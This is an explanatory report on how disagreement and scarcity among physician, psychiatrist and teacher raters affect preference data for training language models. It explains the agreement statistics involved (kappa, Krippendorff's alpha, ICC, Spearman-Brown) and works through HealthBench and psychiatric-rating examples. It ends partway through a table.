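# Expert rater disagreement and scarcity in medical and teaching preference data

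## How expert judgments become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from a great deal of ordinary text. Developers then train them further on preference data, which are records of people's judgments of the models' answers. A rater either chooses between two or more answers or scores each one. For a model that gives health advice or tutors students, the natural raters are physicians and teachers, and developers use their judgments both to train the model and to test it afterwards.

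Physicians and teachers who supply preference data often disagree about which answer is good, and their time is expensive, so very few of them rate any one item. HealthBench is a large test of health answers that physicians helped to build and mark. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 94% of its marked cases had exactly two physician raters, which leaves no majority to follow when the two disagree.

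### Two replies that divide competent people

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has felt hopeless for weeks and sees no point in telling anyone. The chatbot answers warmly, reflects back what she wrote and suggests that she talk to a doctor or a therapist, but it doesn't say that it is an AI. Psychiatrists disagree about how to rate such replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on mental health. One gave high marks for "boundaries" only when the reply reminded the user that she was talking to an AI and not to a professional, reasoning that the text can't show how isolated she is or whom else she might consult. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and pointed towards professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible within psychiatric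 practice.

The tutoring case comes from *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026). In the math problem, Jason has 120 miles to drive and wants to get home in exactly an hour and a half. He drives the first half hour at 60 miles per hour, and the student must find the average speed he needs for the rest of the trip. The answer is 90 miles per hour, because he has 90 miles left and one hour to cover them, but the student insists on 60. In one possible reply, the tutor asks a guiding question about whether Jason would arrive in time if he drove at 60 for the whole trip. In the other, the tutor gives a more direct hint, reminding the student that only one hour remains and asking how that changes the speed.

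Three of four annotators preferred the guiding question and one preferred the hint. All four had degrees in natural language processing or computer science, so the split is not evidence of how teachers would choose, though teachers could plausibly disagree in the same way. Petukhova and Kochmar attribute the disagreement to differing views of teaching rather than a difference in quality, and add that the better choice would depend on the student's confidence and persistence.

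### From judgment to trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any new answer a score meant to predict what the raters would prefer. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the policy so that its answers scored better.

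No person judges the answers in that last step, so the policy is trained only on what the reward model learned from the raters, including their quirks. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

InstructGPT's raters were contractors who had passed a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people". Physicians or teachers can replace those contractors without changing the training method. LearnLM, a model for education, follows this pattern. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that LearnLM's developers used human preference data to make it follow teaching instructions more closely.

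### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Let A be the guiding question in Jason's case, with a reward of 1.6, and B the direct hint, with a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.1, so the probability that A is preferred to B is $1/(1 + e^{-1.1})$, or about 0.75. If the rewards were equal, it would be 0.5.

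Training fits the rewards to the recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had given to that choice. With the rewards above, the penalty is 0.29 for a vote for the guiding question and 1.39 for a vote for the hint. If the four annotators' votes were the only data on this pair, a reward difference of about 1.1 would minimize the total penalty, so the formula would reproduce the three-to-one split. With only one annotator's vote, the penalty keeps shrinking as the difference grows in favor of the chosen response, so training pushes the model towards certainty in whichever response that annotator chose.

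The predicted preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.6 and 100.5 would give the same 0.75, so the reward model cannot learn from a comparison whether both answers are poor.

A more serious problem for expert data is the assumption that all raters share a single underlying reward for each answer, so a split vote is treated as chance variation around a common ranking. This may fairly describe four people hesitating over two similar hints, but it fits the psychiatrists badly, since each had a settled standard and would probably vote the same way again.

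Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, using the change in each answer's probability relative to the starting model as its reward.

### Scoring against a rubric

The main alternative to learning from comparisons is to write down what a good answer must contain. A rubric is a list of such criteria, often weighted. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training reward for medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that rates answers in place of a person, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

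$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall at 0.9.

For example, a rubric for replies to the user who feels hopeless might have four criteria: the reply suggests professional help (essential), acknowledges her distress (important), avoids posing as therapy (pitfall) and states that it comes from an AI. The two psychiatrists would disagree about the weight of the last criterion. That weight could affect how the warm reply, which omits the statement, compares with a cooler one that includes it but doesn't acknowledge her distress.

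| Weight of "states that it is an AI" | Warm reply, no statement | Cooler reply, with statement |
|---|---|---|
| Essential (1.0) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Optional (0.3) | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The order reverses. A rubric makes the disagreement visible, unlike a bare vote, but someone still has to choose the number.

Petukhova and Kochmar ran into this problem when they scored tutoring replies with a weighted sum over eight criteria, using weights set by hand after reading the dialogues. In one dialogue, a student had miscalculated 6 times 9 + 2. A reply that explained the order of operations received the full 4.55 points. "Great try! What was your first step?" received 3.30 because it only partly identified the mistake and did not locate it, yet the human annotators preferred it because it made the student do the thinking. But among 22 pairs that all four annotators saw and whose scores differed by more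 than half a point, the annotators' choices matched the weighted scores in 88% of cases.

Rubrics seem to help when used as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over policies trained on a judge's direct score from 1 to 10. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. Summing rubric items with fixed weights was more transparent but sometimes brittle. The same judge model scored the policies in both training and testing, so the size of the gain is less certain. For tutoring, *PEARL* (2026) describes a related design in which a judge model scores a whole dialogue on dimensions such as accuracy, answer leakage and emotional support, and an unfinished dialogue cannot earn a positive reward.

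### What the expert has to do

Pairwise choice is the least demanding format for an expert. She reads two answers and picks one, without needing a fixed idea of what a "4" means on a rating scale. But her choice doesn't show how much better she found that answer, or which of several qualities decided it.

A five-point rating carries more information but depends on raters using the scale consistently. Jafari and colleagues described the scale points for each of their eight factors and held a 90-minute calibration session on practice items. Each psychiatrist then gave 2,880 ratings. They still disagreed, with one giving a 4 where another gave a 2.

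Asking raters only whether a reply meets a specific criterion narrows the question further. HealthBench's physicians made about 61,000 of these judgments. "Does the reply recommend seeing a doctor?" is quicker to answer than "How good is this reply?", though whoever writes the criterion must then make much of the difficult judgment.

Experts now apply that judgment by writing rubrics, which is slow work. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in more detail, in a study by the company Canvas Medical of its own note-writing software. A clinician read the transcript of a consultation and the patient's history, compared three to five machine-written notes, named the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria.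 The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note outscored the worst on all three scoring runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. This is a strict test of whether a rubric consistently matches its own author's choice, but another clinician might have named a different note as best.

The most demanding label is a corrected or newly written answer, because the expert must write a good reply rather than recognise one. The answer can be used both as a text to imitate and as the winning side of a comparison. *PERSA* (2026) uses professors' written feedback in the second way, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model. Pairs built this way can be too easy to tell apart, however. Petukhova and Kochmar tested another group's tutoring reward model, which had been trained partly on pairs of expert and novice replies. It picked the expert's reply 83% of the time, but its choices matched human ones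 only 69% of the time when the replies were closer in quality. Novices often write little more than "try again", so a model can learn to pick out their replies without learning much about good teaching.

### Why medicine and teaching belong together

In both medicine and teaching, the outcome that matters comes long after the rating. One of the psychiatrists said that a reassuring answer "might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years". A tutor's reply succeeds if the student can solve the next problem alone, which the transcript does not show.

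The text also leaves out much that a professional would want to know. The psychiatrists could not see the user's age or support at home, and one said of rating, "I might imagine a different person than you do". The annotators of Jason's problem knew nothing about the student's persistence. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a HealthBench prompt more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. Even with full context, more than one answer may be acceptable, so raters can disagree without either having made a mistake.

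Medical and teaching raters have different references for resolving disagreements. Medical raters can check a dose or a referral against clinical guidelines. The guidelines help less with judging tone or whether a reply should disclose that it comes from a machine. Jafari and colleagues point out that mental health guidelines are written for clinicians who follow a patient over time, not for rating a single reply. A mathematics tutor usually has an undisputed solution instead of guidelines. In the problem about Jason, for example, raters agree that he must average 90 and disagree only about how to help the student reach that answer.

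Tutoring developers also have a rough substitute for waiting to see what real students learn. They can test a simulated student after the lesson and reward the tutor for what that student has learned. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors this way and finds that whether the reward favours teaching over simply telling depends on how learning is measured. Expert judgment is still needed, because the simulated student is a language model and the reward gives the tutor no reason to be encouraging. For mental health answers, where one psychiatrist said "There's no blood test for a good response", even a rough test of this sort is hard to imagine.

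The harms also differ. Bad mental health advice can reinforce a delusion or, at worst, contribute to a death. A tutor who gives the answer away deprives the student of a chance to work it out, but there will usually be another problem to practise on. The scoring schemes reflect this difference. HealthBench's criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, so a criterion can penalise a dangerous statement heavily. Petukhova and Kochmar's weighted sum deducts an eighth of a point out of 4.55 for revealing the correct answer, because a student who is stuck may need to be told.

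## How agreement between raters is measured

Two physicians may agree that a reply meets a criterion because they recognised the same quality in it, or because they both mark nearly everything as met. Several statistics are designed to distinguish these cases. The appropriate statistic depends on the kind of label and the number of raters, and different statistics can give very different values for the same data.

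### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. In HealthBench, physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so percent agreement was 77.5%. But the physicians chose "met" 77.0% of the time, and two people who picked "met" at random at that rate would also agree quite often.

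Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula in full:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the share of items the first rater put in category $c$ times the share the second rater put there, summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

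With HealthBench's figures, two random graders would both choose "met" with probability 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.593, and both choose "not met" with probability 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.65, and

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

The physicians achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. This figure is approximate because the calculation assumes two graders per case. About 6% of cases had three to five, and larger groups are more likely to include a disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the share of grader pairs that disagreed as about 22.0%, which would put kappa nearer 0.38. The calculation also uses the same 77% rate for both graders, since the published figure pools 186 physicians.

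### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and counts every disagreement equally. That suits a label like "met" or "not met", but on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. A weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, though still for only two raters. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to count a difference:

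$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. For categories, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, the difference is usually squared, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

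When two raters have put every item into a category, alpha and kappa match only if both raters use the categories at the same rate, and even then only approximately unless the sample is very large. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, describes them as equivalent in this case, but they differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose one grader marks 90 of 100 replies as met and a stricter one marks 60, all of them among the first grader's 90. They agree on 70 replies. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each grader's own rate and comes to 0.29. Alpha uses the two graders' pooled labels, which gives a higher estimate of chance agreement and so a lower score, about 0.20.

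Alpha can fall below zero even when neither rater reverses the other's ranking. If one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4, two ratings of the same reply always differ by two points, while two ratings drawn from the whole pool differ only about half the time. Measured as the average squared difference, the observed disagreement is 4 and the expected disagreement is about 2, so alpha is about −1.

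Something similar probably happened with the three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies. Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for "boundaries", where one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2. They take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but a consistent difference in strictness would be enough to produce it.

### The intraclass correlation

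For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Think of each rating as the sum of the item's real level, the rater's general leniency and a remainder that covers everything else. Each part contributes some variance to the ratings. The ICC is the share contributed by the items:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

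$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

In ICC(2,1), the "2" means that the same raters score every item and are treated as a random sample of a larger population of raters. The second number is how many ratings are averaged into each score, so ICC(2,1) describes one rater's scores and ICC(2,k) describes the mean of k raters' scores. Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists' ICC(2,1) was 0.269, so differences between the items accounted for about 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings. For boundaries alone, it was 0.087. This low but positive value means the psychiatrists' orderings of the replies agreed slightly, which supports interpreting the negative alpha as a difference in how strictly they scored.

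ICC(1,1) is for designs in which different raters score each item. ICC(3,1) leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, so it measures consistency and ignores differences in leniency. If one rater gives three replies 4, 5 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 1, ICC(3,1) is 1, while ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all three single-rater versions. Nearly equal values mean there is no systematic bias between raters, and a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value means there is some.

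Which version of the ICC matters depends on how developers will use the ratings. The consistency ICC is relevant when a rater compares two answers, because her general leniency raises both scores equally and doesn't change which answer scores higher. Leniency does affect the result when developers pool raw scores from different raters or set a minimum score that a safe reply must reach.

| Kind of label | Raters | Suitable statistic |
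|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as met/not met or a choice between A and B | The same two throughout | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories | More than two, or some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha with 0/1 differences |
| Ordered grades, such as "poor" to "excellent" | Two | Weighted kappa |
| Ordered grades | Any number | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal differences |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | ICC, or alpha with squared differences |

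Many studies treat a five-point scale as numerical and report an ICC, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Jafari and colleagues therefore also report alpha.

### How many raters a reliable average needs

If one expert's rating is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910, predicts how much this helps. Let $T$ be the variance that comes from real differences between items and $E$ the rest, so that the reliability of one rater is $\rho_1 = T/(T+E)$. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging k raters leaves $T$ as it was and divides $E$ by k:

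$$\rho_k = \frac{T}{T + E/k} = \frac{kT}{kT + E}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T + E$ turns $T$ into $\rho_1$ and $E$ into $1 - \rho_1$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

For the psychiatrists' pooled value, three raters give 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which is the ICC(2,k) that Jafari and colleagues report. Solving for k shows how many raters a target reliability $\rho^*$ would need:

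$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1(1-\rho^*)}$$

To reach 0.80 from 0.269 takes about eleven psychiatrists per reply. To reach it from 0.087, the value for boundaries, takes about 42.

| Raters averaged | All factors pooled | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.323 |
| 11 | 0.802 | 0.512 |
| 42 | 0.939 | 0.800 |

The formula has predicted agreement well where researchers have tested it. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) used 353 word pairs that 13 people had each rated for similarity of meaning. The ICC was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of all 13. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from paid online workers. Agreement between the two sets rose from 0.574 with one rating per pair to 0.940 with the mean of 13, and the formula's predictions were close across this range,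 even when given only two ratings per pair.

But word similarity is a much easier case than psychiatry. The workers were more or less interchangeable, and their errors probably had little in common. The estimate of 42 psychiatrists relies on figures from only three, and it assumes that the other 39 would be drawn at random from the same profession. Three psychiatrists who disagreed unusually much or unusually little would change the estimate a great deal.

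The formula is also limited to means. Many datasets settle disagreements by majority vote on yes-or-no labels, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for that case. A rough substitute is to use the share of graders who chose "met", which is a mean, and to treat HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 as a single-rater ICC. The share from two graders would then have a reliability of about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take about seven graders.

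Wong and Paritosh advise researchers to report both the single-rater and the averaged figure. The single-rater figure describes how consistently people apply the instructions, while the averaged figure describes the data a model learns from, provided the developers average the ratings.

### Separating the sources of variance

The ICC divides the variance among items, raters and everything else. A variance decomposition extends this to as many sources as the design can separate. In HealthBench, each judgment depends on the physician and the criterion as well as the reply. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with terms for the physician and the criterion. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in met/not-met labels and criteria for 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%.

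The physician share measures leniency, or how much more often some physicians choose "met" than others overall. The criterion share measures how much more often replies meet some criteria than others, which isn't disagreement. The residual is harder to interpret because it contains everything the model leaves out, and the model has no term for the case. Borgohain and Mariathas read it as case-specific disagreement plus chance variation in each physician's judgment, but it must also contain real differences between replies, including ones that both graders saw and marked alike.

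The approximate kappa gives a rough size for that part. With yes-or-no labels and graders who say yes at the same overall rate, kappa is close to the share of variance that two graders of the same case have in common, here about 36%. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that. The other 20 or so must come from the replies, and the published decomposition includes them in the residual. That leaves about 60% of the total variance for disagreement and chance, still most of it but well below 82%.

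A physician's strictness may also depend on the criterion. She may be strict about emergency referrals but relaxed about expressions of uncertainty. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this interaction, the criterion share fell by half and the residual stayed the same. Some of the apparent difference between criteria was therefore a difference in how physicians applied them. If so, even more of the residual, perhaps 28 points, consists of real differences between replies.

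A physician may also object to a particular reply for reasons her colleagues don't share, or she may judge it differently on another day. To separate these two, the same physician would have to mark the same case twice, and no physician did this in HealthBench. Developers can correct for general leniency by subtracting each rater's average, and they can reduce the effect of day-to-day fluctuation by collecting more ratings. Neither step removes a consistent difference in how raters judge a particular kind of reply.

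The term "ICC" can cause confusion because some authors use it for the share of variance due to any component. Borgohain and Mariathas call the physicians' 2.4% an ICC and contrast it with a clinician-to-clinician ICC of 0.43 from another medical benchmark, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.4% is the share of variance due to differences between raters, so lower is better, while the 0.43 is a reliability, for which higher is better. HealthBench's nearest equivalent to the 0.43 is the kappa of about 0.36.

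### Skewed labels, narrow ranges and wrong standards

Kappa can be very low when raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 replies. If each marks a criterion as met in half the replies, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks it as met in 95, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is −0.05. This is often called the kappa paradox, but the low value is informative. In the second case, each grader found five failures, and they agreed on none of them. For a developer training a model to avoid failures, that matters more than the 90% agreement.

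Skewed labels also affect measured agreement between teachers. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated automatic feedback on essays by learners of English. On two criteria, they marked the feedback as insufficient at most twice per batch, and alpha was low because those few marks rarely coincided. When asked whether the feedback was comprehensible, every teacher answered "Yes" for all the cases at one advanced level. Alpha is undefined there because its formula divides by the expected disagreement, which is zero.

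James describes alternatives that define chance agreement differently. Bennett's S treats all categories as equally likely and gives 0.55 for HealthBench. Gwet's AC1 has a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, and it gives about 0.65. The same marks by the same physicians can therefore yield 0.36, 0.55 or about 0.65, depending on the statistic. A published coefficient means little without the name of the statistic, the raw agreement and the share of each label.

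A narrow range of quality has a similar effect on alpha and the ICC. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the answers vary widely in quality, with a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, although the raters are just as careful. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) saw this pattern among educators rating AI lesson plans. Alpha was about 0 when 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 0.27 in a later round, when 52% were.

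Conversely, a wider range of scores can make raters look more reliable. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors, probably because pooling adds differences between factors, some of which drew much higher scores than others, to the differences between replies. The ICC for empathy alone, 0.204, is the better guide for a developer who needs to know whether experts can rank two answers for empathy.

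Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the answers varied about equally in quality. Raters will also tend to look less reliable as models improve, if all the answers they compare come from one strong model. Reporting disagreement in the units of the scale as well helps guard against these problems. Jafari and colleagues report the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean, which was about half a point on the five-point scale.

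High reliability doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelled data in education, gives the example of raters who count a student as engaged if she raises her hand. These raters could agree perfectly and still miss every student who is engaged but quiet. An expert panel with a shared blind spot would make the same kind of error, and no agreement statistic could detect it.

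Averaging can also produce a standard that nobody holds. Suppose that half of all psychiatrists would give a reply a 2 for boundaries and the other half would give it a 4, each half following its own settled standard. With enough raters, the mean would be about 3, and the Spearman-Brown formula would correctly predict a similar mean from another large panel, yet no psychiatrist thinks the reply deserves a 3. If 70% of the panel came from the stricter group, the mean would be 2.6, so the result depends partly on whom the researchers recruit. Jafari and colleagues make the same objection to averaging their own three raters' scores.

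### Thresholds and their limits

Researchers usually interpret these coefficients against published cut-offs. For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues follow the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, who calls values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. By that scale, a single psychiatrist's ratings had poor reliability on every factor, and the mean of three had fair reliability at best. For alpha, Krippendorff sets a stricter standard of at least 0.80, allows tentative conclusions from 0.667, and advises against relying on anything lower.

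*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies a different guideline, by Koo and Li, under which an ICC is poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore poor and 0.80 is good under this guideline, while Cicchetti's rates them fair and excellent. For kappa, Thomas and colleagues note that recommended minimums range from 0.4 to 0.8.

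Thomas and colleagues object to using any such number as a pass mark. They point out that raters should agree much more on "did the tutor use the student's name?" than on "is the student confused?", and that new observers need a kappa of 0.6 to be certified in one established method for observing students' engagement. They also warn against the common practice of having raters discuss their disagreements until kappa reaches 0.80. Unless the researchers record how the raters settled each case, the final figure may only show that some of them gave way. Thomas and colleagues would rather treat low agreement as a reason to find out which items divide the raters and why.

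This objection seems right about the exact cutoffs, since an ICC of 0.41 is barely different from one of 0.39, but it is less persuasive as a reason to tolerate very low values. A single-rater ICC of 0.087 is poor on every published scale, and scores from many raters would have to be averaged to get a reliable result.

Sampling error is another reason not to rely on a precise cut-off. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient, and Jafari and colleagues report an interval of 0.245 to 0.293 for their pooled ICC. An interval that narrow may describe these three psychiatrists well, but it doesn't account for how different another three might have been.

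How much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. Thomas and colleagues observe that data with a low kappa can still supply good teaching examples, because the few items that raters from different backgrounds agree on are likely to be clear. A developer training a reward model has less freedom to use only those items, because the model must also score answers that experts would disagree about.

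## How much physicians disagree, and about what

Older studies of physicians' ordinary work give some idea of how much agreement to expect when they rate chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite figures showing that pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal without being cancerous. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-read biopsies months later repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, but pathologists seem barely more consistent with themselves on atypia than with each other, so much of their disagreement could arise without any difference in standards.

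Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, researchers ran field trials to see whether a second assessment of the same patient led to the same diagnosis. Kappa for major depression was only 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* calls "questionable". Florian Seemüller, in a collection of psychiatrists' comments also titled *DSM-5*, lists higher kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder.

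The clinicians in those trials had met the patient and worked from written criteria. A psychiatrist rating a chatbot's reply sees only text, although she may be answering a much narrower question than a diagnosis requires.

### HealthBench's check on its own marking

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. The 262 physicians who helped build it came from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and its conversations cover 26 specialties. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies, so OpenAI checked how well the model's marks matched those of physicians and how well physicians matched each other. For this check, 186 of the physicians judged replies against 34 standard criteria. They produced 60,896 marks on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion.

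Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's developers, Arora and colleagues, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians in the same range. These figures look low, given that physicians gave matching marks in 77.5% of cases. They are probably macro F1 scores, a stricter measure that scores agreement on "met" and on "not met" separately and then averages the two, so that the rarer "not met" marks count as much as the "met" marks. The macro F1 values that Borgohain and Mariathas give for physicians across HealthBench's themes, 0.57 to 0.73, nearly match the 55% to 75% range.

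Overall, assuming every case had two graders, when one physician chose "met", the other agreed about 85% of the time. When one chose "not met", meaning the reply had failed, the other agreed only about 51% of the time. The two rates average 68%.

Arora and colleagues suggested many causes for the disagreement, including ambiguous criteria and conversations, and differences in specialisation, risk tolerance and preferred communication style. They did not say how much each contributed.

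### What predicts a split

In Borgohain and Mariathas's model, the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in whether a criterion is judged "met", the criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is residual. The physician's share is small, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient physician would choose "met" about 82% of the time and a fairly strict one about 69%. Even so, general leniency accounts for few of the disagreements. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

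The criterion affects whether a reply passes, but it also explains little of whether physicians disagree (3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the model). Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context from the user, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. Criteria that require a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement than criteria about facts or procedures, but this difference accounted for about 1% of the variation.

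Specialty made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. Disagreement was 20.8% for family medicine, 24.1% for emergency medicine and 25.0% for ophthalmology, and none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was statistically significant after correction. Physicians who marked cases within their own specialty disagreed as often as those who marked cases outside it. That last test was weak because the dataset doesn't record physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer them from the cases each physician marked.

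The researchers also trained simple models to predict which cases would divide physicians. The best one used features such as length and wording, and scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing.

Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality, partly because of how quality was measured. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average share of physicians who chose "met", so the same marks determined both quality and disagreement, and an average near one half leaves the most room for a split. In a version of the analysis meant to reduce this overlap, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

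Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. In a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians had already separately labelled the prompts for uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the prompt left no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, making the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty.

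Genuine medical uncertainty has no effect on how much physicians disagree, probably because they were judging a reply and didn't have to settle the medical question. Two physicians may disagree about whether to prescribe a drug after conflicting trials, yet agree that a reply describes the conflict fairly. Agreement is harder when a fact is missing, because each physician may fill it in differently. One might picture a healthy 25-year-old and the other a frail patient on five medicines.

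Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure understates the labels' practical importance. If physicians split on the prompts with missing information as rarely as on the prompts without uncertainty, disagreement in this subset would fall by nearly a third, from about 19% to 13%. This assumes the missing information causes the extra disagreement, but the researchers report no adjustment for the criterion. Physicians may find it harder to judge whether a reply asked the right follow-up question than whether it stated a fact correctly.

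### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues studied only psychiatry and asked for graded judgments, whereas HealthBench covers all of medicine with yes-or-no marks. They wrote prompts for ten kinds of risk, such as a chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts, reinforcing hallucinations or encouraging someone to avoid what makes them anxious. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the imagined user described them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, and the three psychiatrists rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

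Despite their calibration session, the psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight factors:

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
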